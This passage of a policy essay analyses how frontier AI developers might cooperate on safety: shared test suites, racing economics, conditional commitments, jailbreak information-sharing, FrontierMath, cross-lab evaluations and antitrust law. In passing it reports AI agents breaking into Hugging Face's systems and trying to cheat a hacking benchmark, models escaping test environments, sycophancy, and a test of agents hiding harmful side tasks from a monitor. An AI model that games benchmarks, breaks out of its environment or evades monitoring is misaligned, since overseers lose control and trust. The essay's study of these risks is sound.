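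Excluding a developer from the test suite also works against the purpose of safety testing, because that developer may release a more dangerous model and the members would bear part of the harm. Members that want the suite mainly to save money can still do so if they exclude a rival, but members concerned mainly about the rival's accidents would do better to let it use the tests for free.

A single large party can sometimes make an agreement unnecessary. If one developer valued the suite at more than $30m, it would build it alone and the others could use it, however many there were. It would also choose the tests, probably to suit its own models. A foundation or government could also fund the whole suite, or just cover any shortfall. If each developer privately valued the suite at either $4m or $8m, all of them would accept a charge of $4m, which would raise $20m. Another $10m of outside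 money would then guarantee the suite, provided that developers could not use it without paying. Dixit and Olson also describe a kind of coercion that would restore the efficient result, but developers have no power to coerce one another.

### A race with more runners

If four of five developers supply a test suite, the fifth can use it too, but the four cannot prevent an accident at the fifth by being careful themselves. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that companies may all prefer safer development and still underinvest in it because each fears falling behind the others. They wrote that cooperation is easier when companies trust one another, gain a lot by cooperating, lose a lot if nobody does, lose little if others fail to reciprocate, and gain little by cheating. Their argument depends on there being at least a moderate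 advantage to being first, and they acknowledged that AI might not offer one.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much that advantage could matter. The paper models three developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. Slower development gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the dangers of the current level. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning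 it.

Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a developer will accept it. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. Let N be the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ (kappa) the strength of the link between arriving early and winning. A rule that sets the same research share for every developer cannot change who is ahead, so the group accepts another month of delay if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least r.

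A developer choosing alone bears only 1/N of the hazard that its own speed adds. By saving a month it gains r, because it gets its money sooner, plus κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning the prize. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the hazard falls by at least

N × (r + κ(N − 1)π/N) = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at about 7.5% and π at one half. With three developers, the requirement is about 8.3% a month, 33 times what the group would require under a common rule. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the 8.3%.

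| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95%, the maximum | 15 months | 81% |

The figures for three racing developers are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of developers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. He calculated the 69 months from these inputs and several others. He assumed that computing power doubles every six months and that the prize is half the industry's value. He set the usefulness of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's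 judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40%.

Different inputs can give very different results. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule still lowers the risk to 4%, but a racing developer requires only about seven times as much benefit from delay as the group does. If safety research taught developers nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them. The figure of 51 extra months is therefore not a forecast, but the model does give good reason to expect each developer to go faster than the group would choose, as long as delay makes AI safer.

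The effect of adding developers also depends on an assumption. In the table, the total danger at a given research share does not change with the number of developers, and each newcomer brings its own computing power. More developers then race harder because each bears a smaller part of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. Gan also tried a version in which each newcomer adds its own danger. Developers might then slow down as their number grew, but the total risk still rose with each developer added, from one up to five.

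In the model, one developer achieves little by holding back alone. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Limiting all three to 0.06% would lower it to 6%, so the lone developer achieves about a quarter of the possible reduction. Its rivals slow down because they gain slightly less from speed with one fewer serious competitor, but they still compete with each other. The developer that holds back gives up much of its chance at the prize and is still exposed to its rivals' accidents. Even if all three pledged to go slower, each would gain by breaking the pledge.

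A promise to do more safety work is easier to keep, but it does not stop developers from racing. Neither does the September White House accord, which sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, when every developer's safety share was raised from 5% to 25%, the developers increased their research share to 75%, but the risk still fell substantially, from 75% to 54%. The model does not cover how well audits or evaluations work, so it cannot show how much of that reduction a testing agreement would deliver.

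### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that will not restrain itself alone can promise to do so if others do. Anthropic has moved in this direction. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it has adopted "competitor-contingent commitments" meant to keep it in line with the recommendations where it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

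Anthropic's reasoning is close to Gan's. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. The argument also suits a company that wants to keep developing.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the February 2026 version of the policy dropped an earlier commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the old policy had read as an unconditional promise and that making it conditional was a massive change. Rivals and the public could previously expect Anthropic to stop at a certain point whatever anyone else did, but to predict whether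 it will stop now, they also need to know what other developers are doing and whether Anthropic is confident of it.

OpenAI's condition is the reverse, because its safeguards apply unless a rival's conduct gives it reason to change them. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". This wording may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

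The two conditions fail in different ways. If each developer waits until it is confident in the others, they can all wait indefinitely, like the five developers when nobody comes to the talks. A clause that lets companies relax their safeguards can lead one after another to weaken them, each citing the one before. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival limits how far it would relax its own safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has kept that promise.

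A conditional commitment can also raise standards. According to GovAI, Anthropic's February version commits the company to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and it can adopt them at similar cost. A rival considering a new safeguard then has less reason to fear that Anthropic will gain an advantage by going without it.

None of these clauses is an assurance contract that a rival could enforce. Each company wrote its own condition, judges for itself whether the condition has been met, and can rewrite its policy. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. To turn such clauses into a contract, developers would have to name the companies that count toward the condition, define comparable safeguards, and choose an outside party to decide when the condition has been met.

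### Developers outside the deal

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious place to start such a deal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July 2026, TechCentral called Elon Musk's xAI the only major frontier developer outside the forum. The same article did not count Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, though it described them as closing in on the frontier.

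Zhipu released the weights of its latest model openly, and its founder, Tang Jie, argues that broad access makes AI more secure. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot stop them from removing its safeguards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that a US standards body should test every frontier model, open or closed, from any country. TechCentral pointed out that he did not explain how the body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

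Companies that stay out of an agreement to share the cost of tests do it little damage. If the members can pay for the test suite, a Chinese developer's absence does not make it more expensive. An evaluator can also test an outsider's open-weight model without the developer's permission, because anyone can download it. But it can do so only after the release, when a bad result can no longer keep the model from the public.

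An outsider does more damage to an agreement to test models and fit safeguards before release. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use the most capable model that will not refuse, so the members' safeguards prevent only the harm that their models could do and the outsider's could not. That benefit shrinks as the outsider catches up. The outsider's releases could also give members a reason to relax their own rules, under clauses like OpenAI's. Members would still have reason to test for dangers inside their own companies, such as a model that breaks out of its test environment, because a rival's open model does not make that accident less likely.

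Agreements to slow down are the most vulnerable to non-participation. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country that pauses while another keeps going. Using figures from the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because about four-fifths of the follower's progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, Gan calculates that it would catch up in 4.4 months.

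In the same model, some limits that made the leader's development safer raised the risk for the world, because they slowed the leader late in the takeoff period and let the follower catch up when AI was already very capable. Gan models countries, but companies that agreed to pause would face a similar problem if a capable rival had not signed. They could limit the pause to a few months, or let members resume work when an outsider came within a stated distance of the frontier. The second option would require a way to measure that distance, and an outsider that kept its best models private could pass the members before they noticed.

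## Choosing what to share: tests, findings or access to models

Companies that have agreed to cooperate still have to decide what to share. They can pool test questions and the software for running them, findings about weaknesses in their models, money for outside research, or access to the models themselves.

| | Cost to the giver | Can the group keep non-payers out? | How sharing can spoil it |
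|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Expert time to write them, but almost nothing per copy | Yes, until the questions leak | Models learn the answers, or developers tune models to the test |
| Findings about weaknesses | Embarrassment, legal risk and clues about unreleased models | Yes, through a private channel | An attacker learns of a flaw before the developer fixes it |
| Money for outside research | The money itself | Only if the researchers restrict their results | Funders steer the research away from awkward subjects |
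| Access to models | Staff time and, for unreleased models, commercial secrets | Yes | The tester copies the model's abilities |

Developers have so far shared mainly what they can give up easily. They have a confidential channel for findings and a modest research fund. Two of them have also tested each other's models, but only models already available to the public.

### Findings about weaknesses

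Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak, wording that gets past a model's safeguards. The same wording may work on rival models, so warning their developers could prevent harm with very little effort. But the developer would also be admitting a flaw and, if the model is unreleased, revealing to competitors what it can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear that it will lead to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. A private channel reduces some of these risks. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggested that a company's lawyers and press officers might let it share sensitive research with other developers but not with the public.

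The Forum's members set up such a channel in March 2025. All of them signed the agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, after a year of work with their experts and lawyers on its scope. It covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that someone could exploit, such as jailbreaks or tampered training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission, including information about who might be responsible.
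- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in hacking or in making biological weapons.

Members probably find it hardest to share capabilities of concern, because a developer's most worrying new capabilities are often also its commercial secrets.

Members may use what they receive only for certain safety purposes, including testing models and creating training data to close known safety gaps. These two uses can conflict. A model trained on a shared collection of jailbreaks should resist them, but testing it on the same collection then gives little evidence of how it would handle new ones. Members could avoid this by setting part of each collection aside for testing.

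In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that these had helped their efforts to make models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for handling biology and hacking requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends.

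Outsiders cannot judge the extent or effect of this sharing, because the Forum did not report how many items members had shared or who had contributed them, and it gave no example of a flaw that one member fixed after another's warning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a review by a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, had already called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. In May 2026 the Forum said it aimed to publish more lessons over the coming months, but its *Publications* page listed no further progress report by September.

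Because sharing is voluntary, a member can read the others' warnings and send none of its own. In a group of six, the others would probably notice if one member sent nothing, but they could not easily tell whether it was hiding its findings or had none.

The Forum also plans to try sharing with frontier developers that are not members. A warning suits outsiders better than a costly test suite, because it is easy to pass on and a flaw that an outsider leaves unfixed could harm the same public. The law on sharing is less clear. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a US congressional subcommittee in June that companies need clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets them share.

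### Money for outside research

Money is the simplest thing to pool, because contributors reveal nothing about their models. The Frontier Model Forum's budget is small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $2m in 2024 and $3m in 2025. If its six members supplied all of the $3m, they paid an average of $500,000 each. The UK AI Security Institute's budget of £66m a year is more than 20 times the Forum's revenue.

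The $12m AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers, began in late 2023. Its supporters are four companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), three philanthropic organisations and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded Skype. The annual report does not give each supporter's share. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum in 2024, are not among the supporters, but they can use whatever the researchers publish.

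The first round of grants gave $4m to 12 recipients for work on biological risk, other dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by models. The second round, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2m to 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names Apollo Research, which is building monitors to detect scheming by AI agents, and SecureBio, which is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The Forum says it has allocated more than $10m in total, so less than $2m of the $12m may remain.

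The fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The companies whose models the grantees study are therefore now closer to the decisions about who gets the money. The second round of grants came about a year after the request for proposals, and the change of manager may have added to the delay. An agreement to set up such a fund could name a replacement manager in advance.

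The fund has not given researchers early access to models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would pay only for research on models that developers had already deployed. Grantees could build tests that developers might later use before a release, but could not use the money to examine unreleased models themselves.

### Test questions and leaks

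The fund helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio built to find out whether a model can give practical help when laboratory work with viruses goes wrong. The test has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images. Developers' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, has written roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, but is waiting for a review of whether publishing them would help an attacker.

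Sharing a secret test with more organisations makes it more useful but also more likely to leak. Suppose each organisation with a copy has a 5% chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 23% with five copies (1 − 0.95⁵) and 40% with ten. Suppose a leak then puts a fifth of the questions into the training data of a model that would otherwise answer 40% of the test correctly. If the model memorises the leaked answers and still gets 40% of the other questions right, its score rises from 40% to 52% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4).

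The score a developer wants depends on the test. A high score on a mathematics test is good publicity, and a high score on a test of safeguards makes a model look safe, so a developer benefits from training on the questions. On the virology test, a high score is a warning sign, so a developer may be tempted to train the model to refuse or fail those questions while keeping the underlying knowledge.

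Models may also search for test answers themselves. The July issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the AI research group Epoch AI, described OpenAI's models as trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark when they broke into Hugging Face.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI also created FrontierMath, a collection of very hard unpublished mathematics problems. It is a test of general ability, but its history shows what can go wrong when a developer pays for a secret test. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and Epoch had them sign confidentiality agreements. One outsider estimated the cost at $400,000 to $2m.

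Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record FrontierMath score of about 25%, and Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January 2025 a LessWrong user complained in a thread titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many of the mathematicians had not known about the connection.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

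Epoch has given slightly different accounts of what it could have told the mathematicians. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote in the thread that the contract had barred it from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the problems. Epoch later said it could have told the mathematicians that the sponsor was an AI company. The two accounts are consistent if Epoch could mention an AI company without naming it, and Besiroglu said it had told some of the mathematicians this much. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell all of them.

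OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Some commenters wanted the promise in writing, while one of the mathematicians doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it. Others objected that the promise was too narrow, because a developer can fit a model to the test without training on the problems, by running the test on many experimental versions and keeping those that score best.

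The set of 50 problems gives Epoch a way to detect cheating. If a model does much better on the other 250, it may have benefited from their solutions. But a set of 50 can reveal only a large difference. Suppose that a model can really solve 25% of the problems in both sets, and that they are equally hard. The standard error of the difference between its two scores, which measures how far chance alone tends to move it, is

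√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)) = 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points.

By the usual rule of about two standard errors, a gap smaller than 13 points could easily be due to chance. Leaked solutions could therefore raise a score from 25% to 35%, and the 10-point gap would not be clear evidence of a leak.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought o3's score was legitimate, although he said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. OpenAI's privileged access also did not keep it ahead permanently. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 had the top score on a corrected version of FrontierMath.

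According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12. Secrecy probably helped these errors persist, because few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could examine the problems.

A better contract would have stated in writing whether OpenAI could train on the problems or use them to choose between experimental models, and required OpenAI to keep records that an outsider could inspect. Epoch needed the right to tell contributors, before they began work, who was paying and what the sponsor could see. The contract could also have barred OpenAI from announcing a score until Epoch had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen. It could have let other developers buy the same access, or at least required Epoch to publish OpenAI's advantage alongside every score.

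In July 2026, Epoch adopted different terms for a newer test, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch alone owns the test and will sell anyone access to its verifiers, programs that check proposed solutions. Nobody had solved the problems when Epoch chose them, so there were no answers to leak. When the test launched, OpenAI was the only buyer. The design would be hard to copy for many safety tests because a program cannot easily check, for example, whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen.

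### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They published the results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2025) covers its tests of Anthropic's.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested only models that were already public, through the interfaces that software developers pay to use. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some safety filters around its own models that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic had to leave out any test that required reading a model's private reasoning. The companies showed each other their results before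 publication to avoid misunderstandings.

For its largest test, Anthropic had a version of Claude play users in invented situations, and another Claude model scored the conversations. No model was severely misaligned, but all sometimes behaved in worrying ways. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with dangerous requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, when their instructions encouraged it. All the models showed some sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily, but o3 showed less than the others.

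OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaking tests. In tests for made-up answers, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers.

Neither company presented these results as a ranking. Anthropic had built part of its test software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using the software's tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, though some of the tests covered unfamiliar subjects, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out. The exercise could still guide work on later models, but it came too late to affect the release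 of the models it tested.

OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run, and wanted more standard software to make future rounds easier. At Anthropic, Bowman and colleagues thought working directly with a rival took a lot of organising and often required experience with unfamiliar models. They expected such exercises to remain a small part of the company's testing. Neither company set a date for a second round.

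A swap avoids arguments about price if each developer gives about as much as it gets. An even swap is harder to arrange when one developer is well ahead or when the models are unreleased, because the tester learns what its rival is about to sell. The tester could also train its own model on the answers it collects, which is called distillation. Meserole warned Congress that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. He was concerned about large-scale copying that breaks a developer's terms of service, but a contract for testing unreleased models would also have to forbid distillation and limit who could see the answers. Or each developer could give an outside evaluator access to its models and share only the findings.

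### Giving tools away

Bowman and colleagues thought that publishing tests would often work better than arranging exchanges, because others could use them without negotiating. Anthropic was preparing to release several of its own. One was SHADE-Arena, which gives an AI agent an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and measures whether it can complete both without another model noticing the harmful one. Anthropic had already paid to develop these tests, so giving them away cost it little. Outside researchers might also find faults in them. If the tests helped rivals make their models safer, Anthropic would face less risk from accidents involving those models.

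Public institutes have a broader reason to give tools away. The public benefits from testing but cannot easily pay for it directly. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. OpenAI wrote that independent evaluators such as the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, were particularly valuable in providing common software and standards.

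Developers may also write some standards themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to press reports summarised by Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, but its enforcement powers were still unclear in September.

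Free tests can spread one developer's assumptions. Anthropic designed its scenarios about blackmail and other misconduct around Claude's known faults, so they may miss faults that are more common in other companies' models. Published questions can also enter training data, but a framework like Inspect avoids this problem because anyone can use the public software to run private questions.

Free software should lower the price of routine testing, since evaluators no longer have to build their own. Evaluators that only run standard tests may lose customers to those with private questions or rare expertise, because developers can spend less on software and more on specialists. But a developer that mainly wants a reassuring score may choose a free test it knows its model will pass, leaving evaluators with less money to write harder ones. A testing contract could prevent this by requiring some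 private tasks that the evaluator chooses and regularly replaces.

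## Keeping the agreement within competition law

A contract between rivals can be illegal even if both sign it freely and gain from it. Suppose two developers each plan to release a better model in June, then agree to wait until September. Each saves the cost of hurrying, and neither loses customers to the other. Their customers, who had no say in the deal, go three months without the better model. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, protects customers by forbidding some agreements between rivals. The two developers may have wanted the delay for safety testing, but they are still rivals who have agreed to hold back a product.

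### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court reads this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts condemn some agreements per se, meaning without asking what effect they had, and judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are usually condemned per se.

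Safety is only a limited defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In a 1978 US Supreme Court case, a professional society defended a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court declined to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception. AI developers can therefore argue that a joint test leads to better products, but they will struggle to argue that competition itself is too dangerous.

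Customers who win an antitrust case recover three times their loss, and can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies in the agreement. Suppose a court found that an agreement had cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year. Their loss would be $120m and the award $360m. In the earlier example of the $10m test, each developer gained $0.5m. A 1 in 720 chance of paying the whole award would cancel that gain, before any lawyers' fees.

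### Protection for joint research and standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the authorities, plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss, so the award in the example would fall from $360m to $120m. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that well-drafted safety projects could qualify, because the act covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research information. But the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

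Since 2004, the act has also covered organisations that write standards, but it does not protect the companies that take part in their work. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might therefore qualify for protection, but its founders could still face triple damages.

Companies can also ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. This process would suit a joint evaluator, because the companies can write the evaluator's rules in advance, but it is too slow for an urgent warning about a jailbreak. The letter does not stop customers from suing.

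The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, used to have general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines described projects that the agencies were unlikely to challenge. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 as outdated, and Felstead argues that this left developers less sure of what they may do.

European Union law has a similar structure. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows those that bring technical or economic progress, share the benefit with consumers and restrict no more than necessary. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts some joint research. Its reasoning, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, is that such research works best when companies bring complementary skills or assets. Competitors generally qualify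 only if their combined market share is 25% or less, which the leading AI developers might exceed. If they did, they would have to justify the project under Article 101 itself.

The EU has also punished companies for agreeing to hold back a safety-related technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875m because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers that agree on a minimum amount of testing should therefore make clear that any of them may do more.

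### Five possible terms, from safest to riskiest

| Term | Legal risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Common test methods | Low | A test designed to make one member's models look better |
| Shared incident reports | Fairly low | Details of unreleased products or launch dates |
| Joint evaluator | Moderate | Shutting out a rival that needs the evaluator's approval to sell |
| Minimum standard for release | Fairly high | A ban on selling any model that fails |
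| Limit on the pace of development | Very high | A general slowdown unconnected to any particular danger |

This ranking is based on general principles, and the result in a real case would depend heavily on the agreement's wording and the companies' market power.

Agreeing on common test methods carries the least legal risk because each developer still decides what to build, when to release it and what to charge. Publishing the methods reduces that risk further, since developers outside the group can use them too.

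Incident reports are riskier because they pass information between competitors. For example, if a developer warns that its model due in March can write working cyberattacks, rivals learn what they will be competing against and when. Developers can leave out launch dates and commercial plans, or send reports through a third party that removes them. The Frontier Model Forum also limits how members may use what they receive, which offers some protection.

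A joint evaluator would see every member's unreleased models, so it could pass the same kind of information between members. Also, if customers or insurers began to insist on the evaluator's approval, a developer that could not get it might claim that its rivals had shut it out of the market. The members could avoid this by admitting any developer for the same reasonable fee, which would still deter free riding by excluding those that refused to pay. Members should also remain free to hire other evaluators.

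A minimum standard for release goes further because it can keep a product off the market. The standard is easier to defend if an independent body writes it and each developer decides for itself whether to follow it. If the developers promise each other not to sell any model that fails, they have agreed to restrict what customers can buy and would need strong evidence that the standard made products better.

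An agreement to limit the pace of development comes closest to the output restrictions that courts condemn per se. Felstead considers a scheme in which developers would tell one another when a model failed a safety threshold, then all stop developing models of that kind until they had adequate safeguards. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily treat it as an output restriction. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow down together with one to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. Calling a slowdown a research project would probably not make it lawful if the companies had privately agreed to delay their models.

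Section 1 applies only to agreements, so it does not stop a developer from slowing down on its own. The conditional promises in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies are therefore less risky than a contract would be. Turning them into a contract would make them more dependable, but it would also create the agreement that a plaintiff has to prove.

OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that is close to building AI able to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help. The two could then be making an agreement to restrict output, which could breach competition law.

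### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a limit on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to control it. He also feared that a more capable group of AI agents, as badly behaved as those that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He did not want to stop training new models, but he thought an extra year or two before they reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer.

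His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this even if its rivals did not. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Holland & Knight suggests, for example, that a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate might have to pass further safety checks before its developer could continue. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

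Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult. He wanted the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, and made his pledge to bring in evaluators the same day. But he wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin giving the public confidence.

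The two men were probably each right about a different part of the plan. A developer needs no exemption to invite evaluators in, because it can do so without consulting its rivals. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver as letting competing developers discuss joint limits on pace. Without a waiver, even the discussion could later become evidence of an agreement.

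### The customers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which made the subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their claim that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

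ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept a company's right to slow down by itself and to ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to the companies acting together without an exemption. The 1978 engineers' case supports that objection.

They may find it harder to prove that the companies agreed on anything. Much of the reported evidence is public. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably to Amodei's essay on the day he published it. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judged that neither his response nor Altman's fully endorsed the plan. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several developers said competition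 made it too hard for any company to slow down alone, but that statement asked governments to support a global effort. None of these messages, as reported, set a speed limit or a date for starting one.

However, an illegal agreement does not have to be written down. On 14 November another judge in the same federal district refused to dismiss a suit accusing Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of jointly restricting the supply of memory chips. The companies said they had acted independently, but the judge compared the alleged conduct to "hawks flying in formation", according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026). Those plaintiffs allege simultaneous production cuts and a 171.8% rise in prices in one year. The AI subscribers would have a much stronger case if they could show a similar simultaneous slowdown. OpenAI paused some training after the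 Hugging Face breach, but it had its own reason.

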